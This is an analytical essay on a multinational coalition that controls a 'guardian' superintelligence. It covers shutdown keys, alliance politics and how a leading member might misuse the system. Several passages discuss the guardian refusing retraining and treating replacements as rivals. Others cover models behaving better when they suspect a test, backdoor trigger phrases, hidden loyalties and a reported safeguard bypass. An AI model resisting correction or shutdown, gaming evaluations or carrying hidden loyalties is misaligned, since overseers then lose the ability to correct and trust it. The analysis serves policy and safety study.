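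Shutdown keys would give outsiders more power than a right to complain. Forethought's kill switches are only for founders, but a version for outsiders might let any three of China, India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa turn the guardian off together. The keys would become useless if the coalition secretly copied the guardian to another site or the guardian disabled the switch. Outsiders would therefore have to monitor every large data centre in the member states, much as the guardian would monitor theirs. The keys would also make the world less safe in one respect, because a group of key holders planning a war could turn off the guardian the night before. Requiring three countries to act together would only prevent a shutdown by one or two reckless governments.

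### A guardian that refuses to break the promise

The ban on loyalty to any single country in Forethought's draft treaty is already a limit inside the AI, but two-thirds of the votes could remove it, so it would mainly protect members from one another. A limit that protected outsiders would have to be one that the members couldn't remove even if they all agreed. It might read:

> The guardian shall not overthrow a government, take territory, or disable nuclear weapons that nobody is preparing to launch, whoever gives the order.

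This would be a new kind of commitment. A treaty relies on later governments to keep it, and on officials and soldiers to refuse orders to break it. Sometimes they do refuse, as in August 1991, when an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament and helped a coup to fail. But a government can usually replace people who refuse. It couldn't easily replace a guardian that did most of its enforcement, and the guardian would refuse the same order from every later government. In Fearon's terms, the coalition might still have a reason to break its promise but would no longer have the power to do so.

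The sample limit is deliberately narrow. If the guardian were simply told to "respect sovereignty", it would have to decide whether sabotaging a secret training run was a violation, and the coalition's mandate would give it a reason to decide that it wasn't. A list of forbidden acts leaves less to interpretation, but it doesn't protect excluded states from anything not on the list, such as spying, propaganda and economic pressure. A nuclear state might accept that because the list would protect its government, its territory and its deterrent, which are probably most of what the 0.3 share represents.

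If the guardian refused only direct orders, the coalition could retrain it until it obeyed. The guardian would therefore also have to refuse retraining, or at least stop working when someone attempted it. The coalition could also train a replacement without the limits, but the guardian could be designed to treat that replacement as a rival superintelligence, which its mandate already requires it to prevent. A leading member that couldn't change the guardian might try to deceive it with false evidence that an excluded state was about to launch its missiles. The members would also still have ordinary armies, though outsiders have long experience of deterring those.

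Many AI safety researchers would dislike this design because an AI that resists correction is one of their greatest fears. If the developers had made a mistake elsewhere in the guardian's goals, they might be unable to fix it. A reasonable compromise would be to let the members shut the guardian down or tighten its limits whenever they liked, but require the consent of a group of excluded states to loosen those limits.

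Under this compromise, a coalition that wanted to break its promise would have to turn off the guardian and train another. Inspectors might notice the new training run. Until it finished, the coalition would have no guardian and excluded states would regain some ability to resist. The delay would be shorter if the coalition had saved a copy of the weights from before anyone added the limits. Outsiders would need to know that every such copy was gone, which is very hard to prove.

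### How outsiders could check the limits

An excluded state would have to believe that the limits were real before it gave up its own weapons or AI project. Inspectors could fairly easily check one part of this, that the data centres were running the same model they had tested. A computer can calculate a short fingerprint from the guardian's weights, and changing even one weight would almost certainly change the fingerprint. Inspectors could compare the tested model's fingerprint with the running model's, if they trusted the equipment that reported it.

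It is much harder to find out what the weights will make the guardian do. In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian uses are so closely mixed that effective inspection would expose a state's military and economic secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce visible differences between military and civilian AI, such as separate hardware for military systems. That wouldn't solve the problem for a guardian, because everyone would already know it could be used as a weapon. Outsiders would need to know what it would refuse to do, and anyone who studied it closely enough to find out might also learn how to steal or defeat it.

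The best available evidence about this kind of checking comes from outside reviews of AI companies. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July 2026. Their best guess in October was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of its safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A guardian's abilities would be enormous, so a coalition couldn't rely on limited abilities for reassurance.

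Outsiders would also worry about what the reviewers couldn't tell them. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public report made the METR reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A foreign government that read only the public version would have formed too favourable an impression. The review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it didn't remove anything. The terms were better for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR saw extensive private data. Anthropic could still remove private information, but METR could disclose that information had been removed and say whether its findings depended on it. An excluded state should demand terms at least as good as these.

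A more basic difficulty is that a model may behave well because it suspects it is being tested. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests models before their release, reported in early December that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, though it doesn't mean that the model was hiding anything.

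There are some signs that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, the same line lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

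Inspectors might do better by looking inside the model. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examined transcripts, and a judge scored them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that 43 per cent scored high enough to indicate that awareness of a test had affected a real choice. Anthropic said little about how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look better or worse. Its *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. The tools can therefore detect some cases in which a model suspects a test, but nobody can yet use them to certify what it would do without that suspicion.

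Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and warns that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on the benchmarks. Testing whether a guardian would keep its promise to outsiders would be harder still, because a coalition might have planted a fault on purpose, such as a secret phrase that switches off the guardian's limits, whereas companies want to find the faults in their own models.

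The model gives a rough idea of how good the tests would have to be. Suppose an excluded state initially sees a 50 per cent chance that the limits are genuine, and believes the coalition will keep its promise only if they are. A guardian with genuine limits always passes the tests. For a pass to raise the state's confidence to 69 per cent, the tests must catch at least 55 per cent of guardians with false limits. If the state starts at 30 per cent, as a rival might well do, they must catch about 81 per cent. If a guardian with false limits can always recognise the tests, they would catch none, and a pass would not change the state's confidence.

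A guardian that could never rule out a test might keep the promise for that reason alone, but a real order to disarm China would come with months of news, military movements and messages that testers would struggle to fake. Letting foreign engineers watch the training from the start is more promising, because they would know what went into the guardian without having to infer it from behaviour. They would also learn a good deal about how to build one. The coalition might accept this if the engineers stayed in a sealed facility and could send out only a verdict, but their governments would then have to trust people they couldn't question about the details.

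### The Baruch Plan

Even with perfect tests, both sides would have to agree on who gives up power first. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on this in 1946. An American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous atomic plant. Bernard Baruch, President Truman's representative, presented a stricter version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no state be able to veto them.

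The United States had only about nine atomic bombs, but nobody else had any. Under Baruch's plan, it would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working. The Soviet Union would have to let inspectors into its territory and give up its chance to build a bomb while the Americans were still armed. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban atomic bombs and destroy all existing ones within three months, and would work out the controls afterwards. The United States would have lost its bombs before it could check whether the Soviet Union was making any.

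The United States tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, which is unlikely to have made its offer more reassuring. In late December, Soviet scientists started their first nuclear reactor. A few days later, at the end of the month, the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and it never took effect.

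Each side's position made sense given what it feared from the other, but a better timetable might still not have produced an agreement. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb, and many historians doubt that he would have accepted serious inspection on any terms. Some Americans also doubted that he would agree and were content to let him take the blame for refusing. The failure is therefore good evidence that talks can publicly break down over the order of concessions, but weaker evidence that the order was the real obstacle.

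A guardian coalition would be asking for more than Baruch did, because he promised that the United States would eventually give up its bombs, while the coalition would intend to keep its guardian permanently. But the coalition would have one advantage over Truman, whose bombs already existed when the talks began. It could install the inspectors, shutdown keys and limits before the guardian was powerful enough to overcome them. Excluded states could suspend their own projects in matching steps and restart them if the coalition removed a safeguard.

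Such steps would let both sides test each other while a breach would still do limited harm. They would work best if the guardian's abilities also grew in steps, with outsiders checking each increase before the next began. A coalition that feared a secret rival would find these pauses hard to accept, especially if it suspected the same outsiders who were asking for more time to inspect.

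## Entrapment and abandonment among the members

Coalition members would have to trust one another as well as win the trust of outsiders. A member's allies could draw it into a conflict it did not choose, which political scientists call entrapment, or withhold help they had promised, which they call abandonment. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, argued that a state can usually reduce one danger only by increasing the other.

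### Snyder's dilemma

If a state promises its ally firm support, the ally has less reason to look for other allies or to withhold help when the state needs it. But the ally may also become more aggressive, because it expects support whatever it does. If the state keeps its promise vague, it can restrain the ally by threatening to withhold support, but the ally may start to doubt the state's loyalty.

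A firm promise to an ally may also deter or provoke the adversary, so a government has to restrain its ally without alienating it and deter its opponent without provoking it. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, tried to do all of this in July 1914 by neither promising France and Russia that Britain would fight nor telling Germany that Britain would stay neutral. His clear warning to Germany came too late to affect its decisions. Snyder notes that historians still disagree about whether a clear stance either way would have prevented the war.

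Which fear is stronger depends partly on which ally needs the other more. Before 1914 France needed Russia more than Russia needed France, so it strengthened that alliance by promising more. With Britain, France had the stronger bargaining position and got the British to promise more. Shared interests also matter, because an ally can hardly entrap a state that would have fought over the same issue anyway. Snyder's *Alliance politics* (1997) developed the theory further using 22 episodes of bargaining between allies from 1879 to 1914.

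The treaty's wording also affects the balance between the risks of entrapment and abandonment. Weak states usually want precise promises because they fear abandonment, while strong states want vague ones because they fear entrapment. Leppo's 2025 dissertation, *Crafting Commitment*, gives the example of the 1951 treaty between the United States and the Philippines. American officials wanted a simple text with conditional support. The Philippines wanted firmer commitments, and dropped its demand for larger reparations from Japan to get them. It got more than the Americans had first been willing to give, but less than it had asked for.

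Leppo also studied two-country defence alliances formed since the Second World War. Those with more precise terms and closer military integration were more likely to experience conflict. This may be because states that expect trouble write stronger treaties, or because strong treaties embolden allies. The difference matters because an alliance whose guardian had detailed standing orders would be about as precise and integrated as an alliance can be.

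Snyder thought the dilemma was fairly mild for NATO during the Cold War. The European members had no alternative alliance to join, and the United States would have defended them in any case, because a Soviet takeover of Western Europe would have threatened its own security. If a guardian could protect American territory whatever happened in Europe or Asia, the United States might have less reason of its own to defend Germany or South Korea.

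### How often allies drag each other into war

Tongfi Kim, a political scientist, argued in 2011 that alliances often entangle states but rarely entrap them. He defined entanglement as an alliance pulling a state into a conflict against its interests. He called it entrapment only when the ally caused the trouble through risky or aggressive behavior that the treaty didn't cover. He thought such cases were rare because governments write their treaties to avoid them, and because a state can refuse to help an ally that started the fight.

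Beckley (2015), in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, examined how far formal alliance commitments had caused American involvement in each of the country's military conflicts since 1948. Over 65 years and more than 60 allies, he found only five cases in which alliances may have drawn the United States in, all of which had other important causes: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. He also found at least four cases in which allies kept the United States from escalating, and seven in which it broke a commitment, restrained an ally, or both. When the United States did overreach, he mostly blamed its own habit of exaggerating foreign threats.

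In RAND's review of the research, *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?*, Priebe, Rooney and colleagues (2021) came to a similar conclusion with a different list of cases. They found that entanglement contributed to the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Libya and to two crises in the Taiwan Strait. They found no case in which the United States fought for an ally that an American promise had emboldened to take risks. The differences between the two lists suggest that whether a case is counted depends a lot on how one reads it.

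Some critics think the danger is greater than these counts imply. David Edelstein and Joshua Shifrinson argued in 2018 that entrapment can take forms short of war. *Thucydides’ Trap or Alliance Trap?* (Wan 2026) argues that weaker American alliances and China's reluctance to form binding ones make war between the two countries less likely. If so, alliances can still trap great powers. Beckley acknowledges that he studied only conflicts, so he could not fully count the occasions when allies helped to keep the peace.

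A more serious limitation is that Beckley and RAND both studied the United States, the ally best able to refuse. Kim observed that a weak ally has little control over a strong one but still faces the consequences of the strong ally's actions. In the late 1950s Japan worried that the American bases on its soil would draw it into a war with the Soviet Union or China, and its treaty gave it no way to influence what the United States did. Peh, Park and Paik (2026), in *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma*, conclude that weak allies often fear both entrapment and abandonment more than strong allies do. Eight of the nine founders on Forethought's list would be in the weak ally's position.

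### How often allies keep their promises

Researchers usually measure abandonment by listing wars, finding every alliance that applied to them, and checking whether the allies fought. Their estimates vary widely.

| Study | Period | Promises kept in war |
|---|---|---|
| Two studies from the 1980s | From about 1815 to 1965 | 23 and 27% |
| Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000 | 1816 to 1944 | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018 | 1816 to 2003 | 50% |
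| Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025 | About 200 years | About two-thirds |

The studies from the 1980s mostly judged allies by whether they had joined the war. In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) judged them by what their treaties required. Many treaties applied only to a particular enemy or region, and others didn't oblige anyone to fight. An ally that promised neutrality and stayed neutral therefore counted as keeping its word. This method roughly tripled the estimate of how often allies kept their commitments.

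Jesse Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann extended the same approach to 2003. The share of commitments that allies kept fell to 50 per cent for all alliances and 41 per cent for defence pacts. Figures from their data in Storm's *Measuring alliance reliability* (2023) imply that allies kept about 36 of 59 defence commitments before 1945 but only 6 of 43 afterwards. On this measure, the United States kept none of its defence commitments after 1945.

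Storm, who wrote the report for Norway's defence research establishment, argues that the measure is too harsh. An ally counts as taking part only if it sends at least 1,000 troops or loses at least 100 people in battle. In 1958, when China shelled islands held by Taiwan, the United States sent a large fleet and escorted supply ships, and the islands held out. Under this measure, the United States broke its promise. Two more of the five American failures come from the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras, both of which the United States had promised to defend.

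The sample also leaves out alliances that deterred every attack. War tested 53 per cent of the defence alliances active before 1945, but only 19 per cent of those active between 1945 and 2003. NATO's defence of its members against the Soviet Union doesn't appear in the sample. The newest estimate, in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025), also shows lower reliability after 1945, especially for alliances with many members, but a few closely related cases account for much of that drop.

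So 14 per cent is far too pessimistic a forecast for the coalition, but even the more favourable estimates leave a real chance of abandonment. All nine founders are democracies, but that may not help much. *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, published by IGCC, a University of California research institute, reports that reliability depends on the strategic situation and on opportunities to break the promise, rather than on democracy or shared values.

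### What carries over to a guardian

The evidence that entrapment is rare depends heavily on governments being able to hold back. Beckley says American leaders managed the risk by putting loopholes in treaties, avoiding costly commitments, and balancing the demands of different allies. Among smaller states, Japan contributed money instead of troops to the 1991 Gulf War, and Germany took no part in NATO's 2011 air campaign in Libya. A government can hold back when the alliance fights with national forces and gives it time to decide.

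The owner of a share in a guardian could do neither. The guardian might have to act within minutes, before the members could consult. Its action would also commit all of them at once, since China could not attack the American part of the guardian's software without attacking the Dutch part. A member that had voted against an operation, or had learned of it only afterward, would still be one of the owners.

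This makes the record a poor guide for the smaller members, but it may still apply to the leading one. With just over half of the votes, the United States could refuse to use the guardian in an ally's quarrel, much as it has refused to send troops. Beckley's finding that allies sometimes restrained the United States applies here only if the United States needs their consent to use the guardian.

The evidence on abandonment needs a different adjustment, because defending an ally with the guardian would put no soldiers at risk. The United States might be readier to let the guardian defend South Korea than to send an army there. But it would still fear retaliation against its own cities, which has always been the main reason to doubt a nuclear power's promises to its allies.

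A guardian could also ensure that abandoning a member takes a deliberate decision. An ordinary ally can abandon a friend by doing nothing, whereas a guardian with a standing order to defend every member would act unless someone changed the order. That would be a considerable improvement for a small state. But Snyder's point about emboldened allies would then apply fully, because a member sure of being defended could take more risks with its neighbours.

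Abandonment would also be worse if it happened. A NATO member whose allies don't come to its defense still has its own army, but coalition members, barred from building their own superintelligence, might also have let their armed forces shrink. They would then depend entirely on a guardian AI that the leading member might be able to withhold. The US order that cut off foreign users in June 2026 gives them some reason to worry about this.

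### A vote on disabling China's data centres

Suppose the guardian reports that China is about three weeks from completing a superintelligence at four sites. The United States asks the coalition to let the guardian disable the sites. Approval requires votes from the United States and five of the other eight founding members, as in one reading of Forethought's plan. The Netherlands and South Korea say they will vote no.

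The Dutch government thinks the evidence is weak and would rather negotiate. South Korea agrees, but it has more to lose. It is within easy reach of Chinese missiles and hosts some of the guardian's data centres, so China might retaliate there however South Korea votes. It also relies on the guardian to protect it from North Korea. An American official remarks that the coalition will have to "review its priorities" if members don't support one another. Nobody has threatened to leave South Korea undefended, but its government can't be sure that won't happen.

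The United States could remove this fear by promising to defend South Korea regardless of the vote. But it has a reason not to, because, as Snyder pointed out, a vague commitment gives a state more bargaining power over its ally. The same vagueness might tempt North Korea to test whether the United States would still defend South Korea.

South Korea must also consider whether its refusal would achieve anything. It takes four refusals to block the operation. Assume that the Netherlands certainly refuses, the United States certainly agrees, and each of the other six has an independent 20 per cent chance of refusing. South Korea's vote decides the matter only if exactly two of those six refuse, and the probability of this is

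15 × 0.2² × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.25

If the member would lose some protection by refusing, whether or not the operation went ahead, refusing is worthwhile only if the operation would harm it about four times as much as losing that protection. If each of the six had only a 5 per cent chance of refusing, the operation would have to be more than thirty times as harmful as the loss.

A government in this position may well vote for an operation it thinks is a mistake. Several others might do the same, each assuming that the rest were in favour. The coalition could then vote eight to one for an operation that four or five governments privately opposed. Fear of abandonment would have led them into the conflict they feared being trapped in. A secret ballot would help a little, but with nine voters the Americans could probably guess who had voted against it.

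South Korea would do better to find partners before the vote. Together, it and the other three founders outside the Five Eyes (Germany, Japan and the Netherlands) have just enough votes to block the operation. If they jointly announced that they would refuse without better evidence, none of them would annoy the United States alone. Japan might not agree, since it may fear a Chinese superintelligence more than Chinese retaliation.

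South Korea has some experience of restraining its ally, the United States. Peh and colleagues found that in three crises over North Korea's nuclear weapons, South Korea consulted the Americans closely, sought help from other countries, and offered the North incentives to negotiate. In 1994, when the United States was considering air strikes, Seoul opposed sending American reinforcements quickly, worked with China to bring the North back to talks, and agreed to pay most of the cost of a settlement. In 2004 it sent troops to Iraq despite protests at home, partly to make the Bush administration more willing to compromise over North Korea. In 2017 President Moon Jae-in insisted that nobody take military action on the peninsula without Seoul's consent.

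These efforts probably helped, though Peh and colleagues caution that other things also mattered in 1994, including former President Carter's visit to Pyongyang and American awareness of how much damage a war would do. The efforts also took months, but in the guardian crisis South Korea would have three weeks, and perhaps much less if the United States argued that there was no time for a vote.

Even a successful refusal might not keep South Korea out of the conflict. The United States could attack the sites with its own missiles. If China then struck back at American territory, a collective-defense mandate would bring the guardian into the war, along with the four states that had blocked the operation.

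### Unanimity, opt-outs and majority rule

Voting rules affect the two fears differently. Take a small member in two situations. In the first, an outsider attacks it, and each of the other eight governments has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing to defend it. In the second, the United States wants an operation that the small member opposes, and each of the remaining seven has a 50 per cent chance of agreeing. If the governments decide independently, the rules have these results:

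| Rule | Chance that the guardian defends the member | Chance of the unwanted operation |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 43% | 0% |
| The United States and five other founders | 90% | 23% |
| Majority of shares, which the United States has alone | 90% | 100% |
| Opt-outs, with each state deciding for its own data centres | 90% that the American ones help | 100%, without the member's data centres |

Real governments would watch the same crisis and influence one another, so the exact numbers mean little. Unanimity removes a member's fear that the others will vote it into a conflict, but makes abandonment much more likely because any one government can block a rescue. Majority rule by shares makes abandonment less likely and entrapment more likely, but a small member's protection is only as reliable as the American promise to it. The rule requiring five other founders is better for small members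 because it keeps the protection at 90 per cent while making the unwanted operation far less likely.

Opt-outs work well in ordinary alliances because an adversary can see whose aircraft are overhead. They would do little to protect an owner of the guardian. If the guardian attacked China's networks, China would have trouble finding out which data centres had taken part, and might not believe the coalition's answer. A member that often opted out would also give the others an excuse to opt out of defending it.

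The coalition could use one rule for defending members and another for acting against outsiders that had not attacked. The guardian could have a standing order to defend any member against an armed attack, which the others could suspend only by a unanimous vote, while an operation against an outsider that had not attacked would need the consent of nearly all members. These rules would considerably reduce the fears of both abandonment and entrapment, but only if the members kept the two kinds of action separate. The sample collective-defense mandate does not, because it treats an outsider's attempt to build a superintelligence as preparation for an attack. The United States would also give up its freedom to decide whether to risk a war for a small ally. It kept that freedom in the North Atlantic Treaty, so it would probably resist the standing order.

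### Dual keys and the Multilateral Force

NATO's European members feared abandonment, in which the United States would not use its nuclear weapons to save Europe, and entrapment, in which it would use them and start a nuclear war there. In the late 1950s the United States agreed to station 60 Thor missiles in Britain, and soon afterwards 30 Jupiter missiles in Italy and 15 in Turkey. Under a dual-key system, an American officer and an officer from the host country both had to approve a launch.

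The second key let the host prevent a launch from its own soil, but it could not make the Americans turn theirs. It therefore gave the host no protection against abandonment, and it gave only partial protection against entrapment. The Jupiter missiles in Turkey made the country a target during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, even though the crisis was about Soviet missiles far away in Cuba. Turkey's key gave it no say in the American blockade of Cuba. President Kennedy then secretly promised the Soviet Union that he would remove the Jupiters from Turkey, without consulting the Turkish government. A South Korean key to the guardian's data centres in South Korea would have the same weaknesses, because the guardian could act from other sites and the United States could bargain with China without consulting South Korea.

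The Multilateral Force was a more ambitious attempt, and the closest precedent for a jointly owned guardian. Under the version the United States promoted from 1963, NATO members would own and pay for a fleet of 25 surface ships carrying 200 nuclear missiles. Each ship would have a crew of several nationalities, so that no single government could take it. The United States mainly hoped to give West Germany a share in nuclear weapons without it building its own. The Americans tested a mixed crew on one of their destroyers, though the ship did not carry the kind of nuclear missiles planned for the fleet.

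The members never settled who could fire the missiles. If every owner had a veto, the Soviet Union might doubt that the fleet would ever fire. If most of them could fire it without American consent, the United States might be drawn into a nuclear war it had voted against. The American government insisted on its own veto, but Europeans would then have been paying for missiles that the United States could still withhold. France opposed the plan, Britain offered a different one, and only West Germany strongly supported it. President Johnson stopped pressing for it in December 1964.

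Disagreement over control was only one reason for the failure. Britain and France also had their own nuclear forces, and the Soviet Union strongly objected to any German share. But Forethought's plan combines joint ownership with an American veto in much the same way, and its smaller founders might ask what they were getting for their money.

NATO instead set up the Nuclear Planning Group, where allies have discussed since 1967 how and when the alliance might use nuclear weapons. The United States kept the final decision over its own weapons. A similar group for the guardian could give the smaller members influence over its standing orders before a crisis, when they would have time to object and less reason to fear losing protection. But they would have to get those orders built into the guardian, or the leading member could ignore the orders in a crisis.

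West Germany could accept having no share in the missiles partly because about a quarter of a million American soldiers were stationed there. A Soviet invasion would have killed many of them, and the United States could hardly have stayed out. The guardian's data centres could give the countries that host them similar protection if it couldn't work properly without the ones in Germany or South Korea. The United States would then have to defend those countries to keep its own protection. But it would also have a strong reason to build spare capacity at home, and each new data centre there would make the allies a little easier to abandon.

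## When one member redirects the guardian to its own advantage

A leading member with enough data centres at home to abandon its allies could also use the guardian for purposes they never agreed to. It might only pass a foreign government's negotiating position to its trade ministry, or it might take over the whole system. The other members would have trouble detecting small abuses. They would notice a takeover at once, but by then they might be unable to do anything about it.

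### Four routes

The closest research concerns coups within a single country. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways in which advanced AI could help a small group seize power. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to the leaders alone. They could also build secret loyalties into systems that other people trust, or get sole access to superhuman abilities in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. Forethought's shorter version names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters.

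A government that redirects a guardian has an easier job than most coup plotters, because it already has courts, police and an army. It may not even have to break its own laws, if it can order the company that operates the guardian to run a particular search or cut off another member. Many employees who would refuse to join a coup would follow their lawyers' advice to obey a lawful order.

The member could also send soldiers into the data centres on its territory, which would hold half of the guardian's chips in Forethought's plan. Seizing them would be fast, but everyone would know, and it would achieve little if the guardian won't work for whoever controls them.

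A hidden loyalty takes more preparation, because someone who helps to train the guardian would have to make it favour one member in ways that rarely show. It might favour an American president rather than the United States, and Americans would then need the allies' auditors as much as Germans would. Forethought's draft treaty would forbid such loyalty, but nobody can yet test a model well enough to be sure that it has none.

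The last route leaves the guardian's goals and owners alone and changes only what it knows. Suppose the guardian thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a foreign data centre hides a forbidden training run. Intelligence agencies make ten independent observations of the site. A guilty site looks suspicious in 60 per cent of observations and an innocent one in 20 per cent. Two of the ten look suspicious and eight look normal. With all ten, the odds of guilt are

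(1/9) × (0.6/0.2)² × (0.4/0.8)⁸ ≈ 0.004

or about 0.4 per cent. If the leading member passes on only the two suspicious observations, and the guardian doesn't know about the others, the odds become (1/9) × 9 = 1, which is a probability of 50 per cent. Nobody has told the guardian a single lie.

Something similar happened before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The American claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories relied heavily on an informant handled by German intelligence. The Germans had doubts about him, but the public case for war left these out. A guardian would be harder to mislead if every member fed it information directly and it had a count of each agency's observations. But the smaller members may have few satellites or spies, so most of the evidence would still come from the United States.

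| Route | Who has to cooperate | What the other members would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Legal order to the operator | A minister and the company | Perhaps nothing, unless the order cuts them off |
| Seizure of data centres | Soldiers or police, and some technicians | Everything, immediately |
| Hidden loyalty | A few people who train the guardian | Probably nothing until it mattered |
| Slanted information | An intelligence agency | Decisions that keep favouring one member |

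Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and sharing the most capable systems among several parties. A coalition already shares its system formally. But two cases, neither involving a guardian, show that formal sharing may give little protection when the country that hosts the system changes its rules.

### Britain and the atomic bomb

Britain began serious work on an atomic bomb in 1941 with its Tube Alloys project, before the United States started the Manhattan Project in 1942. On 19 August 1943, Churchill and Roosevelt signed a secret agreement in Quebec to pool their resources (International Churchill Society, 2023). The agreement barred each country from using the bomb against a third country, or giving information about it to a third party, without the other's consent.

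Britain therefore had a veto over the most powerful weapon in the world. In the same agreement, which noted that the United States was bearing most of the cost of production, Britain conceded that the American president would set the terms on which it would share any commercial advantages after the war. Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, quotes this clause. British scientists moved to America to work on the bomb, and in July 1945 Britain formally consented to its use against Japan.

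In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a further promise of "full and effective co-operation" on atomic energy. By the following April the committee that managed the partnership was seeking clarification of the promise, according to letters in the State Department's files. Britain wanted help building its own atomic plants, and Truman denied that he had promised any.

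Congress passed the McMahon Act without knowing what Roosevelt had agreed to. The act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, put atomic research under a civilian commission and banned sharing restricted data with any foreign country. When it took effect at the start of 1947, British scientists still working in America lost access to papers they had written days before, according to *Quebec Agreement*, an encyclopedia article. In January 1947, Britain decided to build its own bomb.

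Congress did not learn of the Quebec Agreement until 1947 (International Churchill Society, 2013). Legislators were furious that a foreign government could veto the use of American bombs. In January 1948 Britain gave up the veto in return for a limited exchange of information. It had some bargaining power because it shared control of Belgian Congo uranium that the United States needed. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952, but full cooperation resumed only in 1958, after it had also tested a hydrogen bomb.

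Much of the debate over the Act was about whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy. The exposure of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, which included a British physicist, had also made Congress more anxious about secrecy. Congress was not plotting against Britain, and by some accounts Senator McMahon later told Churchill that it would never have passed the Act if it had seen the agreement.

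A coalition could avoid part of this problem with a public treaty that the US Senate approved. But when an act of Congress conflicts with an earlier treaty, American courts apply the act. If Congress passed a conflicting law, the company that ran the guardian would have to obey it, even though the United States would be in breach of the treaty.

Britain also recovered in a way that a coalition member could not. Its scientists remembered how the bomb worked, and it had the factories to make one within six years. A shut-out member's engineers can't memorize the guardian's weights, and if the member started training its own superintelligence, it would become the guardian's next target.

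### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, was for the public. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary.

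The letter required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, with no exception for allies or Anthropic's foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

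The government cited national security, but its letter gave no details. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said this gave Fable "the operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the bypass narrow and the order a misunderstanding. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that many weaker models could find the same flaws. The government seems to have believed the danger was real, though it may have misjudged it.

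Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation also lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence if a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using these powers to restrict every foreigner. The department had also said in three earlier opinions that using software over the internet is not an export.

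Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was valid. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework plausible but doubted that remote use of a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called the order's legal basis novel and uncertain. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the order a week later. The models had been off since the first evening, so the legal doubts did not help anyone who needed the models in the meantime.

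Other departments didn't have to agree either. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told Congress in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need to.

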